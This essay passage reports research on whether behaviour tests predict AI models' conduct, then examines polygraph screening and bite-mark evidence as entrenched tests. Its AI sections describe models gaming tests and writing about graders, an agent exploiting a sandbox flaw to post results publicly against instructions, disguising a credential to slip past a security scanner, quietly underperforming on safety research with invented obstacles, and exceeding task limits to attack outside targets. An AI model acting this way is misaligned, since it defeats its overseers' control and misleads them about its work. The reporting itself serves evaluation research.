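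Even a perfect forecast would miss any kind of deception that the AI grader overlooks, because the same grader is used to count both the forecast and the outcome. Very rare failures are also hard to forecast. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The rate being forecast also changes after release, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next.

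Independent testers can use a weaker version of the method without the developer's private records. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified which of two models behaved better only 63.9% of the time.

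### How testers measure evaluation awareness

One reason to replay real conversations is that they don't look like tests, which should reduce evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The leading models did much better than chance.

Williams and colleagues used that method and two others on GPT-5.2. In the second, an AI monitor searches the model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. The third looks for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, whether or not the model has decided that it is being tested.

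| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Traditional behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The first row shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The other two rows cover cases where the model raised the subject itself, but they leave out any suspicion it didn't write down. For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of real use, so replaying largely solved the problem for chat.

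OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut the rate at which its o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information in tests, from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the model might also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement hard to interpret. By March 2026, OpenAI had named o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as models whose awareness of being tested had influenced the results of behaviour tests.

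Its researchers traced some of this awareness to a stage of o3's training that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. During that stage, the share of behaviour tests that the model identified in writing as behaviour tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose in a scenario where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

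In that same scenario, which pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in that training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether further training had taught the model to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

Models have since become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models had to follow rules about their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate of written suspicion is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, although the test doesn't show that Astra hides its suspicions.

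### Awareness in tests of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs commands and changes things as it goes. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

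OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, because several models had produced the original work. A judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, but Astra still suspected a test much more often than models did in real work.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks and Sol received 73. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work, although the remaining tasks may include some in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

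Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and was more cautious about its own results. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100, so Astra's rate was about 200 times lower. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI says that people can treat tests with written metagaming much like tests whose answers a model saw in training.

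Anthropic and OpenAI report that their newest models, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, recognise tests even more often than earlier models did. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests should be getting more misleading over time. That would follow if recognising a test always made a model look better than it is, but in one careful comparison it seems to have had the opposite effect.

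### When a test makes a model look worse

On November 3, 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test called "Respect Warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. According to Infobae, all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. But whether they respected the warning depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They respected it in 46.1% of test runs overall, in 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads).

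Those guesses explain the gap better than awareness alone. A model passes a prompt-injection test by ignoring instructions that turn up where they shouldn't, and a warning in the middle of a task can presumably look like such an instruction. A model that thinks it is in a prompt-injection test would then ignore the warning and fail the actual test. OpenAI had noted in March that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards.

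But the guesses may not explain the whole difference. Some scenarios probably made the warning look more genuine than others, and a clear warning would make it easier both to guess the purpose and to do the right thing. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only approximately match the test runs to real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

Models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models, within limits. The gap between test and real-use scores was up to 27 points larger for some models than for others, which means a model that leads by 20 points in the test could still be the worse one in practice. And with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

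These results make poor scores harder to interpret as well as good ones. A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nothing in the test is real or because it has misunderstood what the tester wants. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the misbehaviour they see is a lower bound on misbehaviour after release. OpenAI now says that a model's awareness of being tested can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour.

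### The long-running model

Some failures don't show up in tests because nobody has thought to look for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, it soon did things that the company's tests hadn't caught.

In one case, staff asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public instructions for the task said to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and later used the method in their own record-setting entries.

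In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential in its work. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and had its program rejoin them as it ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. The model explained this openly in its comments to the user. A check that examines one action at a time can miss a plan like this, because each step may look acceptable.

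Tests designed for models that stop at the first obstacle couldn't have measured what this model did after an hour of trying. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the missed cases to be minor. It then restored limited access.

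OpenAI also found that models that improved on the tests it had built from real incidents went on to behave more safely in use. It didn't publish figures, but this is the kind of evidence that behaviour tests need, and it suggests that real failures are a better source of test questions than testers' imaginations. But someone has to experience a failure before it can become a test. OpenAI deals with this by starting with a small, monitored release that it can pause. That worked here because the failures were visible and fairly mild.

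### Covert underperformance in safety research

In August 2026 OpenAI found a failure that was much harder to see. GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety research without disclosing it. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one researcher using Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

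OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to measure the problem. The two versions of each task had the same technical content, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

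The researchers then excluded certain runs to see what might explain the six-point gap. The gap was still 5 points without open refusals, and 4.7 when they also excluded runs in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back help. It fell to 0.75 only when they excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Doubt and poor work clearly go together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

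OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as reporting that most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that its monitors didn't flag them. A monitor that checks written reasoning for bad intentions will miss a model that does less without explaining why.

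The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Astra on safety research, using exercises that Souly and colleagues had earlier run on other models. OpenAI reported in September that the institute had found no sabotage and very few refusals. That is compatible with the paired-task result, because the institute was looking for sabotage and warned that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour. Mediocre work on a hard task doesn't stand out as sabotage or any other problem until someone compares it with the same model's work on a matching task, as the paired tasks allowed.

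### Questionnaires and actions

An easy way to test a model's behaviour is to describe a situation and ask what it would do, or to ask how far it agrees with a list of statements. Critics argue that such questionnaires don't capture how an agent acts. A questionnaire sums up a situation in a few sentences and usually makes the moral issue obvious. An agent has to notice the issue among files, error messages and half-finished work. It can do almost anything its tools allow, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A model that does well on a questionnaire may therefore still act badly as an agent.

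The UK AI Security Institute's other test of Astra supports the critics. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it invented false identities and wrote harmful code for an unrelated software project. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

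The institute also read Astra's reasoning in a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong. The reasoning addressed the limits of the task in every run, yet Astra often exceeded them. A questionnaire would probably have shown, correctly, that Astra could recognise that the limits mattered, but this ability didn't determine whether it stayed within them.

This test has a weakness too, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the result is much less alarming. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. A model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real could do serious damage if it made that mistake once.

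The case against questionnaires is weaker for chatbots, because when someone asks a chatbot for medical or financial advice, its answer is the behaviour that matters. A well-chosen set of questions can sample that behaviour directly. If the questions are about what the model would do as an agent, testers need separate evidence that its answers match its actions.

### What behaviour tests can support now

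Behaviour tests are most useful for comparisons. A developer can run the same tasks on two versions of a model to learn whether a known problem has got worse, particularly if the difference is large and both versions detect the test at similar rates. If the newer version detects tests much more often, the developer needs other evidence before calling a better score an improvement. Replayed conversations can also give a rough forecast of how often common misbehaviour will occur in chat, usually within a factor of two to five. That is accurate enough to reveal a large increase, but not to guarantee that the rate will stay below a precise limit.

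The tests are much weaker evidence that a model won't do something rare and disastrous. Replaying ordinary conversations is unlikely to reveal such behaviour, and a test designed to provoke it is usually easy for the model to recognise. This is why OpenAI also uses auditor agents to search for serious failures and monitors its models while they work. Monitoring can still miss misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one learns what the model would have done next.

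Evidence that a test predicts behaviour can also go out of date. Newer models may detect that a test environment is artificial when earlier models did not, and people give more capable models new tasks and tools. Developers therefore have to compare test results with behaviour in real use for each major release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

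## How did bite-mark comparison and the polygraph outlast the evidence against them?

Comparing a test with real outcomes helps only if institutions act on the results. Scientists have reviewed the polygraph and bite-mark comparison several times and found serious faults in both, but American institutions kept using them. Courts mostly refused to admit polygraph results as evidence, but security agencies used the polygraph to screen their own staff. Courts accepted bite-mark comparison as evidence, and dentists who had doubted the method came to believe in it.

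### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner then infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) dates the first polygraphs to the early 1900s.

Most polygraph studies have looked at the comparison question test. The examiner asks relevant questions, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and comparison questions about misdeeds that many people have committed. In theory, a liar reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an honest person to the comparison questions.

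The polygraph is meant to detect deception, but it measures arousal, which has many causes. An innocent person who is afraid of not being believed may react as a liar would. The main scientific review of the test, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), cites evidence that truthful people can react this way if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

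How well the test can work also depends on what the examiner is trying to find out. When police investigate a known event, such as a theft, both sides usually know what a truthful answer would be. When an agency screens its staff, it has no particular event to ask about, so the questions have to be general. Employees asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know if a careless remark to a spouse counts. Some honest employees may feel they are lying, and some who have broken a rule may feel they are telling the truth. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the agency wants to predict what they will do.

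### What the 2003 review found

The council, part of the US National Academies, did its review under contract to the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. It found 57 studies it could use to measure accuracy, but considered most of the relevant research too weak to have won funding from the main US science agencies.

The National Research Council compared polygraph studies using an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious recording than a randomly chosen truthful person. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 for seven sets from real investigations. The index isn't the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on the threshold for failing and the proportion of people tested who are lying. Results varied widely.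 At thresholds where about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43% to 100%.

The council thought the polygraph was probably less accurate in everyday use than in these studies. The laboratory volunteers, many of them students, had usually taken part in a mock crime shortly before the test and had little to lose by failing. In studies of real investigations, researchers often learn the truth from a confession, and a failed test can itself lead to one. A guilty person who passes and never confesses may therefore be missing from the data. Examiners also tend to know something about the case beforehand, which can affect how they conduct the test.

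Even so, the council concluded that in people who haven't learned how to beat the test, the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth about a specific event "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Physical or mental tricks can change everything the machine records, and a trained spy has the motive and resources to learn them.

There was much less evidence for screening. The council found one flawed field study of job applicants and four laboratory studies that partly imitated screening. It judged that the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening than for investigating a known event.

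### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council illustrated the problem with an imaginary agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected from real polygraph tests, and worked out the results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
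| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, the polygraph catches eight of the ten but also fails 16% of the employees who aren't spies. In total, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, only 41 people fail and about one in 20 of them is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

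The threshold that limits false alarms gives the right verdict on 99.5% of employees, but an agency that passed everyone without a test would be right about 99.9% of them. Passing the test lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The council worried that agencies would nevertheless feel reassured when employees passed and relax their other security measures.

The same test looks far better in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per correct detection more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. So someone who has seen the polygraph work well in police investigations can't assume it will work for screening.

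Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but when the condition is rare they usually have a more accurate test for anyone who tests positive. Nobody has such a follow-up test for spying, so the agency would have to investigate all 1,606 people by slower methods or damage the careers of hundreds of loyal employees. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. If agencies screened with it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

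### Why courts exclude the polygraph and agencies keep it

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to let a murder defendant use an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court held that a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field before an expert can testify about it. Many other courts adopted this standard, known as the Frye rule.

In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced the Frye rule in federal courts with a requirement that judges decide for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*). *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) lists what they may consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Since 2000, Rule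 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has also required experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Some states still use a version of the Frye rule.

Most American courts exclude polygraph evidence under either standard, although some allow it if both sides agreed to this before the test. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists disagreed about its reliability.

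Agencies don't have to justify the polygraph to a judge in this way before they use it. A looser standard makes some sense for them, because an agency can follow up a failed test with an investigation, while a jury may convict someone on it. But the outcome is almost the reverse of what the evidence supports, because courts exclude the polygraph when the question is about a specific event, where it works best, and agencies use it for screening, where it works worst.

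The Department of Energy began screening staff with polygraphs in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from its weapons laboratories. It tested about 800 people at first, and that autumn Congress directed it to expand the programme to 13,000. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1983 that the evidence didn't establish the validity of polygraph screening. In 2001 Congress told the department to revise the programme in light of the council's forthcoming review. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress criticised the department's first response to the review. In October 2006 the department stopped screening people unless it had a specific cause.

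The change reduced the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. But the department's list of causes for testing included random selection and requests from other agencies, so some employees still faced a test without being suspected of anything. The intelligence agencies kept using the polygraph for both screening and investigations.

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI gave employees polygraph tests to find out who was leaking information to reporters. A search for a leaker concerns a specific event, but it can involve testing many innocent people. Suppose 20 people saw a document and one of them leaked it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%, about three innocent people would fail, and anyone who failed would have about a 21% chance of being the leaker. A failed test would help investigators decide whom to investigate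 first, but it would be a poor reason to fire someone.

Whether polygraph screening is an entrenched test depends on how an agency uses the results. The council found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph, so a well-informed agency might still choose it to find leads. An agency that dismissed or rejected people solely for failing the test would be much harder to defend.

### The polygraph examiners' defence

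The American Polygraph Association, the largest US group of examiners, cites 80 research projects since 1980 that put the test's accuracy between 80% and 98%. It accepts that few of them looked at screening, which it blames on a lack of funding. It also argues that laboratories can't reproduce real conditions, and that screening should be about as accurate as other uses because the machine records the same bodily reactions.

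Even at the association's highest accuracy figure, most of the people who failed a mass screening would be loyal. If the polygraph were right about 98% of spies and 98% of loyal employees, it would catch nearly all ten spies in the council's imaginary agency, but about 200 loyal employees would also fail. Only about one in 21 of those who failed would be a spy. An agency might be willing to investigate 210 people to find ten spies, but at 80% accuracy it would have to investigate about 2,000 people to find eight.

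The argument about bodily reactions doesn't account for differences in the questions. The machine may record a racing heart equally well in both settings, but a vague question gives honest people more reason to be nervous. The association is right that laboratory studies don't reproduce real-life stakes, but higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy, because both liars and innocent people may react more strongly to the relevant questions when they have more to lose. Its members also defend the polygraph as a way to deter misconduct and obtain confessions, uses that depend less on its accuracy than on whether people believe in it.

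### How bite marks got into court

In bite-mark comparison, a forensic dentist compares a mark on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Until the mid-1970s, forensic dentists mainly identified disaster victims by comparing their teeth with dental records. Saks, Albright and colleagues (2016) explain in *Forensic bitemark identification* why most of these dentists thought bite marks were a different problem. After a plane crash, a dentist has whole sets of teeth, often X-rays, and a limited list of passengers. A bite mark shows only a few teeth, on skin that stretches and swells, and almost anyone might have made it.

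Three dentists thought *People v. Marx* (1975), a Californian murder case, was a justified exception. The victim had been bitten on the nose, where the skin is firm, and the mark was three-dimensional and unusually clear. The teeth that made it were also unusual. The dentists testified that they couldn't tell those teeth apart from the defendant's, but one stressed that they had refused to give an opinion in many other cases.

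The defence objected that the method was new and didn't have the general acceptance in its field that California's version of the Frye rule required. The appeals court replied that the dentists had used established techniques, such as X-rays, models and photographs, and that jurors could look at the results and judge for themselves. But these techniques only produced clear images of the wound and the teeth. Nobody had shown that a dentist could identify a biter from them.

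The defence also relied on an earlier Californian ruling against calculating the odds of guilt from guessed probabilities. The court said the ruling didn't apply because the dentists hadn't used numbers. Saks and colleagues point out that the dentists still made an assumption about how rare the defendant's teeth were. Leaving out the number made that assumption harder to challenge.

Later courts cited *Marx* as if it had established that bite marks in general could identify people. In *People v. Milone* (1976), an Illinois court heard three dentists for the prosecution and four for the defence. The defence's dentists cited publications showing that their field had reached no consensus, but the court found general acceptance anyway. It reasoned that if dentists could identify disaster victims by their teeth, they could identify biters too, and it left any doubts about the science to the jury.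 Two years later, in *People v. Slone*, a California court accepted the testimony of three forensic dentists as proof that their field accepted the method.

In an early Texas case, a burglar left behind a half-eaten piece of cheese, and the sheriff got the suspect to bite another piece. A firearms examiner compared the two and declared a match. The defence objected only on procedural grounds, so the appeals court that upheld the evidence in 1954 didn't consider whether the method worked. Twenty years later, another Texas court relied on that decision to dismiss the argument that bite-mark comparison was unproven.

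These rulings changed what dentists believed. Before 1974, few would have claimed they could identify a biter from a mark on skin. Once judges accepted such claims, forensic dentists became heavily involved in murder and sexual assault cases, and some testified that they were certain who had made the bite.

*Daubert* told judges to look at the science and not just at what a field accepted, so it should have stopped them from accepting a method only because earlier courts had. But in *Burke v. Town of Walpole* (2004), a federal magistrate judge accepted bite-mark comparison by citing cases that cited other cases. A bite-mark match had led to the plaintiff's arrest, and DNA had later cleared him. When Saks and colleagues published their review in 2016, they knew of no American court that had ever ruled bite-mark testimony inadmissible.

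### Foundational validity and validity as applied

One court came close to rejecting bite-mark comparison in 2005. In *Ege v. Yukins*, a federal judge reviewed a murder conviction that depended heavily on a dentist's testimony. The dentist had said that, of the 3.5 million people in the Detroit area, only the defendant could have made a mark on the victim's cheek. The judge called the evidence unreliable and granted relief, but blamed that dentist's record and use of a number rather than bite-mark comparison itself. Other dentists regularly made the same claim without a number, by saying that a defendant was the only possible biter.

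The judge had missed a distinction that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) later drew in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), between a method's foundational validity and its validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it gives consistent and accurate results, with measured error rates low enough for its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method properly, did so in the case, and didn't overstate the result. PCAST matched the two ideas to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and be reliably applied.

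The judge in *Ege* faulted one dentist's work, which is a question of validity as applied. But if a method lacks foundational validity, even the most careful dentist can't produce a trustworthy match with it.

When a method depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wants more than one research group to test many examiners on samples whose true source the researchers know. It doesn't accept long experience, professional certificates or agreement among practitioners as substitutes, because none of them shows how often examiners are wrong.

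### What happened when researchers tested the examiners

Dentists have to recognise a bite mark before they can say who made it. In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) showed photographs of 100 injuries to dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO), forensic dentistry's main certifying body. Of the 103 dentists they contacted, 39 completed all 100 cases (later accounts give 38). The dentists had no information about the cases and had to say whether the photographs were good enough to judge, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct tooth marks.

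The dentists had an average of about 20 years' experience with bite marks. According to Saks and colleagues, they all agreed on whether the photographs were good enough to judge in only four of the 100 cases. In 71 cases, fewer than 70% agreed on whether the injury was a bite. At least 80% gave the same answers to all three questions in only 14 cases.

The study's volunteers may not be typical, and a dentist in a real case might have better evidence than photographs. Nobody knew the right answers, so the study measured reliability, not validity. But when two dentists disagree about whether an injury is a bite, at least one is wrong. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 15.07* (2016) says that political and organisational pressures within the ABFO delayed the study's publication. Some commissioners considered this a breach of scientific ethics.

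PCAST also reviewed other studies in which the correct answers were known. In a 1975 study, people who matched photographs of bites to sets of teeth chose the wrong source 28% of the time for fresh bites and 84% of the time for day-old bites. In a 2001 study, ten certified dentists had a false positive rate of 15.9%. In a 2010 study, researchers used a machine to make bite marks on live pigs. When they left the correct teeth out of the set of possible sources, certified dentists wrongly matched the bite to another set of teeth 17% of the time.

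Several of the studies, including the one from 2001, always or nearly always included the true source among the choices. That makes the task easier than in real cases, where police may have the wrong suspect, so the error rate in real cases may be higher.

With a false positive rate of 17%, a match would multiply the odds that a suspect was the biter by only about six (1 / 0.17), even if dentists never missed a true biter. If other evidence gave a suspect a one in 11 chance of being the biter, a match would raise it to about 37%. In a 1987 murder trial in Texas, a dentist told the jury that there was a "one to a million" chance that someone other than the defendant, Steven Mark Chaney, had made the mark.

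PCAST concluded that bite-mark comparison was far from having foundational validity. It thought the chances of making the method valid were so low that it advised against spending much money on trying.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, then examined the assumptions behind the method. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Bitemark Analysis*, completed the review, which NIST had first published as a draft. NIST found that the evidence didn't support any of the method's three key premises:

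- Each person's front teeth form a unique pattern.
- A bite transfers that pattern accurately to human skin.
- Examiners can accurately record and interpret the features that identify the biter.

An identification needs all three premises to be true. Even if everyone's teeth were unique, a few blurred marks on swollen skin might fit many people. The evidence for uniqueness is also weak. Saks and colleagues describe researchers who measured dental patterns far more precisely than anyone can measure marks on skin. Even so, people were more likely to match someone else as the database grew.

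### The dentists' defence

The ABFO sent the Texas commission a summary of research in its favour. It argued that human teeth are generally unique, citing a 2007 study that found no two identical sets of front teeth among dental models from 50 people who had worn braces. The ABFO conceded that skin doesn't record impressions reliably, but said it sometimes preserves distinctive features.

Its best example was a study of bites in pig skin, in which researchers could sometimes show that a mark fitted only 5%, or even 1%, of the people in their database. Such a result would be useful, but in an area with 3.5 million people, 1% is 35,000. The summary described the study as only foundational research, so the study gives little support to courtroom claims that only one person could have made a mark.

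Some dentists claim only that they can rule suspects out. This is plausible when, for instance, a clear mark shows a tooth that the suspect doesn't have. The American Bar Association's *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony* notes that even the critical 2009 report on forensic science by the National Academies accepted that the process can sometimes reliably exclude people. But a dentist first has to establish that the injury is a bite, and the Freeman and Pretty study suggests that this step is often unreliable.

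Dentists also objected to how NIST had reached its conclusions. In *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published through the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, they said NIST should have invited experts in their field to comment on its main findings. NIST had brought together experts and others involved with bite marks to discuss the key issues, but this isn't the same as letting practitioners comment on the findings. More consultation might have improved the wording and the recommendations, but it couldn't have supplied the missing evidence.

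Prosecutors and forensic scientists made broader complaints about PCAST. According to Koehler, the FBI and the National District Attorneys Association said PCAST had ignored studies showing that various forensic methods work. The association's president argued that these methods are partly technical skills, so courts shouldn't hold them to scientific standards. The Supreme Court had largely ruled out that argument in 1999, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, which extended judges' duty to check reliability to technical and other specialised testimony.

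Some forensic scientists said that PCAST had undervalued examiners' daily experience. Experience improves judgement when people find out whether they were right. But a dentist who identifies a suspect often learns only that the jury convicted, and the jury may have done so because of the dentist's testimony.

Another objection was that banning bite-mark evidence would "hurt children", since many victims in these cases are small children. The Texas Forensic Science Commission replied that many Texas prosecutors agreed no conviction should rest on bite marks alone. It also did not object to swabbing a suspected bite for DNA, which can identify the biter far more reliably.

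### Wrongful convictions and the law today

The jury convicted Chaney in 1987 despite his nine alibi witnesses, and one juror said afterwards that the bite mark had decided it. He left prison in October 2015, after the dentist who gave the one-in-a-million figure withdrew his testimony and prosecutors agreed that the bite-mark evidence was unsupportable. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals declared him innocent in 2018.

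In Arizona, two dentists told a jury that Ray Krone's teeth had made the marks on a murder victim, and one said he was certain. DNA cleared Krone ten years after he received a death sentence. In Wisconsin, a certified dentist said there was "no margin for error" in matching a bite to Robert Lee Stinson. DNA cleared Stinson after he had spent 23 years in prison.

Estimates of the number of wrongful convictions involving bite-mark evidence differ. The law professor Brandon Garrett discussed seven people who were convicted after bite-mark evidence and later exonerated by DNA, and found that the jury in five of the cases had heard invalid claims of certainty. By August 2017, news reports often gave a figure of 27 wrongful convictions, based on a list by the Innocence Project, which works to free innocent prisoners. Defenders of the method objected that seven of the 27 had never gone to trial.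 The Death Penalty Information Center's *Junk Science* lists at least 65 exonerations from death row, but this figure covers all kinds of discredited forensic evidence.

Defenders also point out that bite marks played a part in only a small fraction of all DNA exonerations. But prosecutors rarely use bite marks, so the error rate could still be high. The experiments are a better guide to that rate, because calculating it from exonerations would require knowing how many people dentists have identified and how many of them were guilty.

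In 2016 the Texas commission recommended that criminal courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until dentists had tested criteria for recognising a human bite and for telling adults' bites from children's. It also wanted proper proficiency tests and a plan for reviewing old cases. The commission noticed that Texas law, under a strict reading, already made the evidence inadmissible, because forensic analysis had to come from an accredited laboratory and no recognised body accredited bite-mark comparison. Most judges probably didn't know this, and courts had admitted bite marks since the cheese case.

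In 2016 the ABFO dropped the terms "The Biter" and "The Probable Biter" from its guidelines and stopped allowing dentists to name an individual as the biter. This rules out the worst testimony, but it doesn't make dentists any better at recognising bites.

The United States still has no national ban on bite-mark evidence. Koehler wrote in 2018 that trial courts routinely admitted it, often because other courts had. The American Bar Association was still reporting on its use in 2024. That July, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Charles McCrory, an Alabama prisoner whose murder conviction rested partly on bite-mark testimony that the dentist had since withdrawn. Sharman's *Zombie Forensics* (2025) lists bite-mark analysis among the discredited methods that American courts still use.

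Bite-mark comparison is therefore a clear example of an entrenched test. If someone invented it now, a judge who applied Daubert properly would find no agreed criteria for a match and false positive rates of around one in six. Judges can exclude the existing method on the same grounds, but they often don't get the chance, because well over 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, as Sharman reports. A suspect who hears that an expert has matched his teeth to a wound may plead guilty before any judge asks whether the method works.

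## Why is electronic fetal monitoring still routine?

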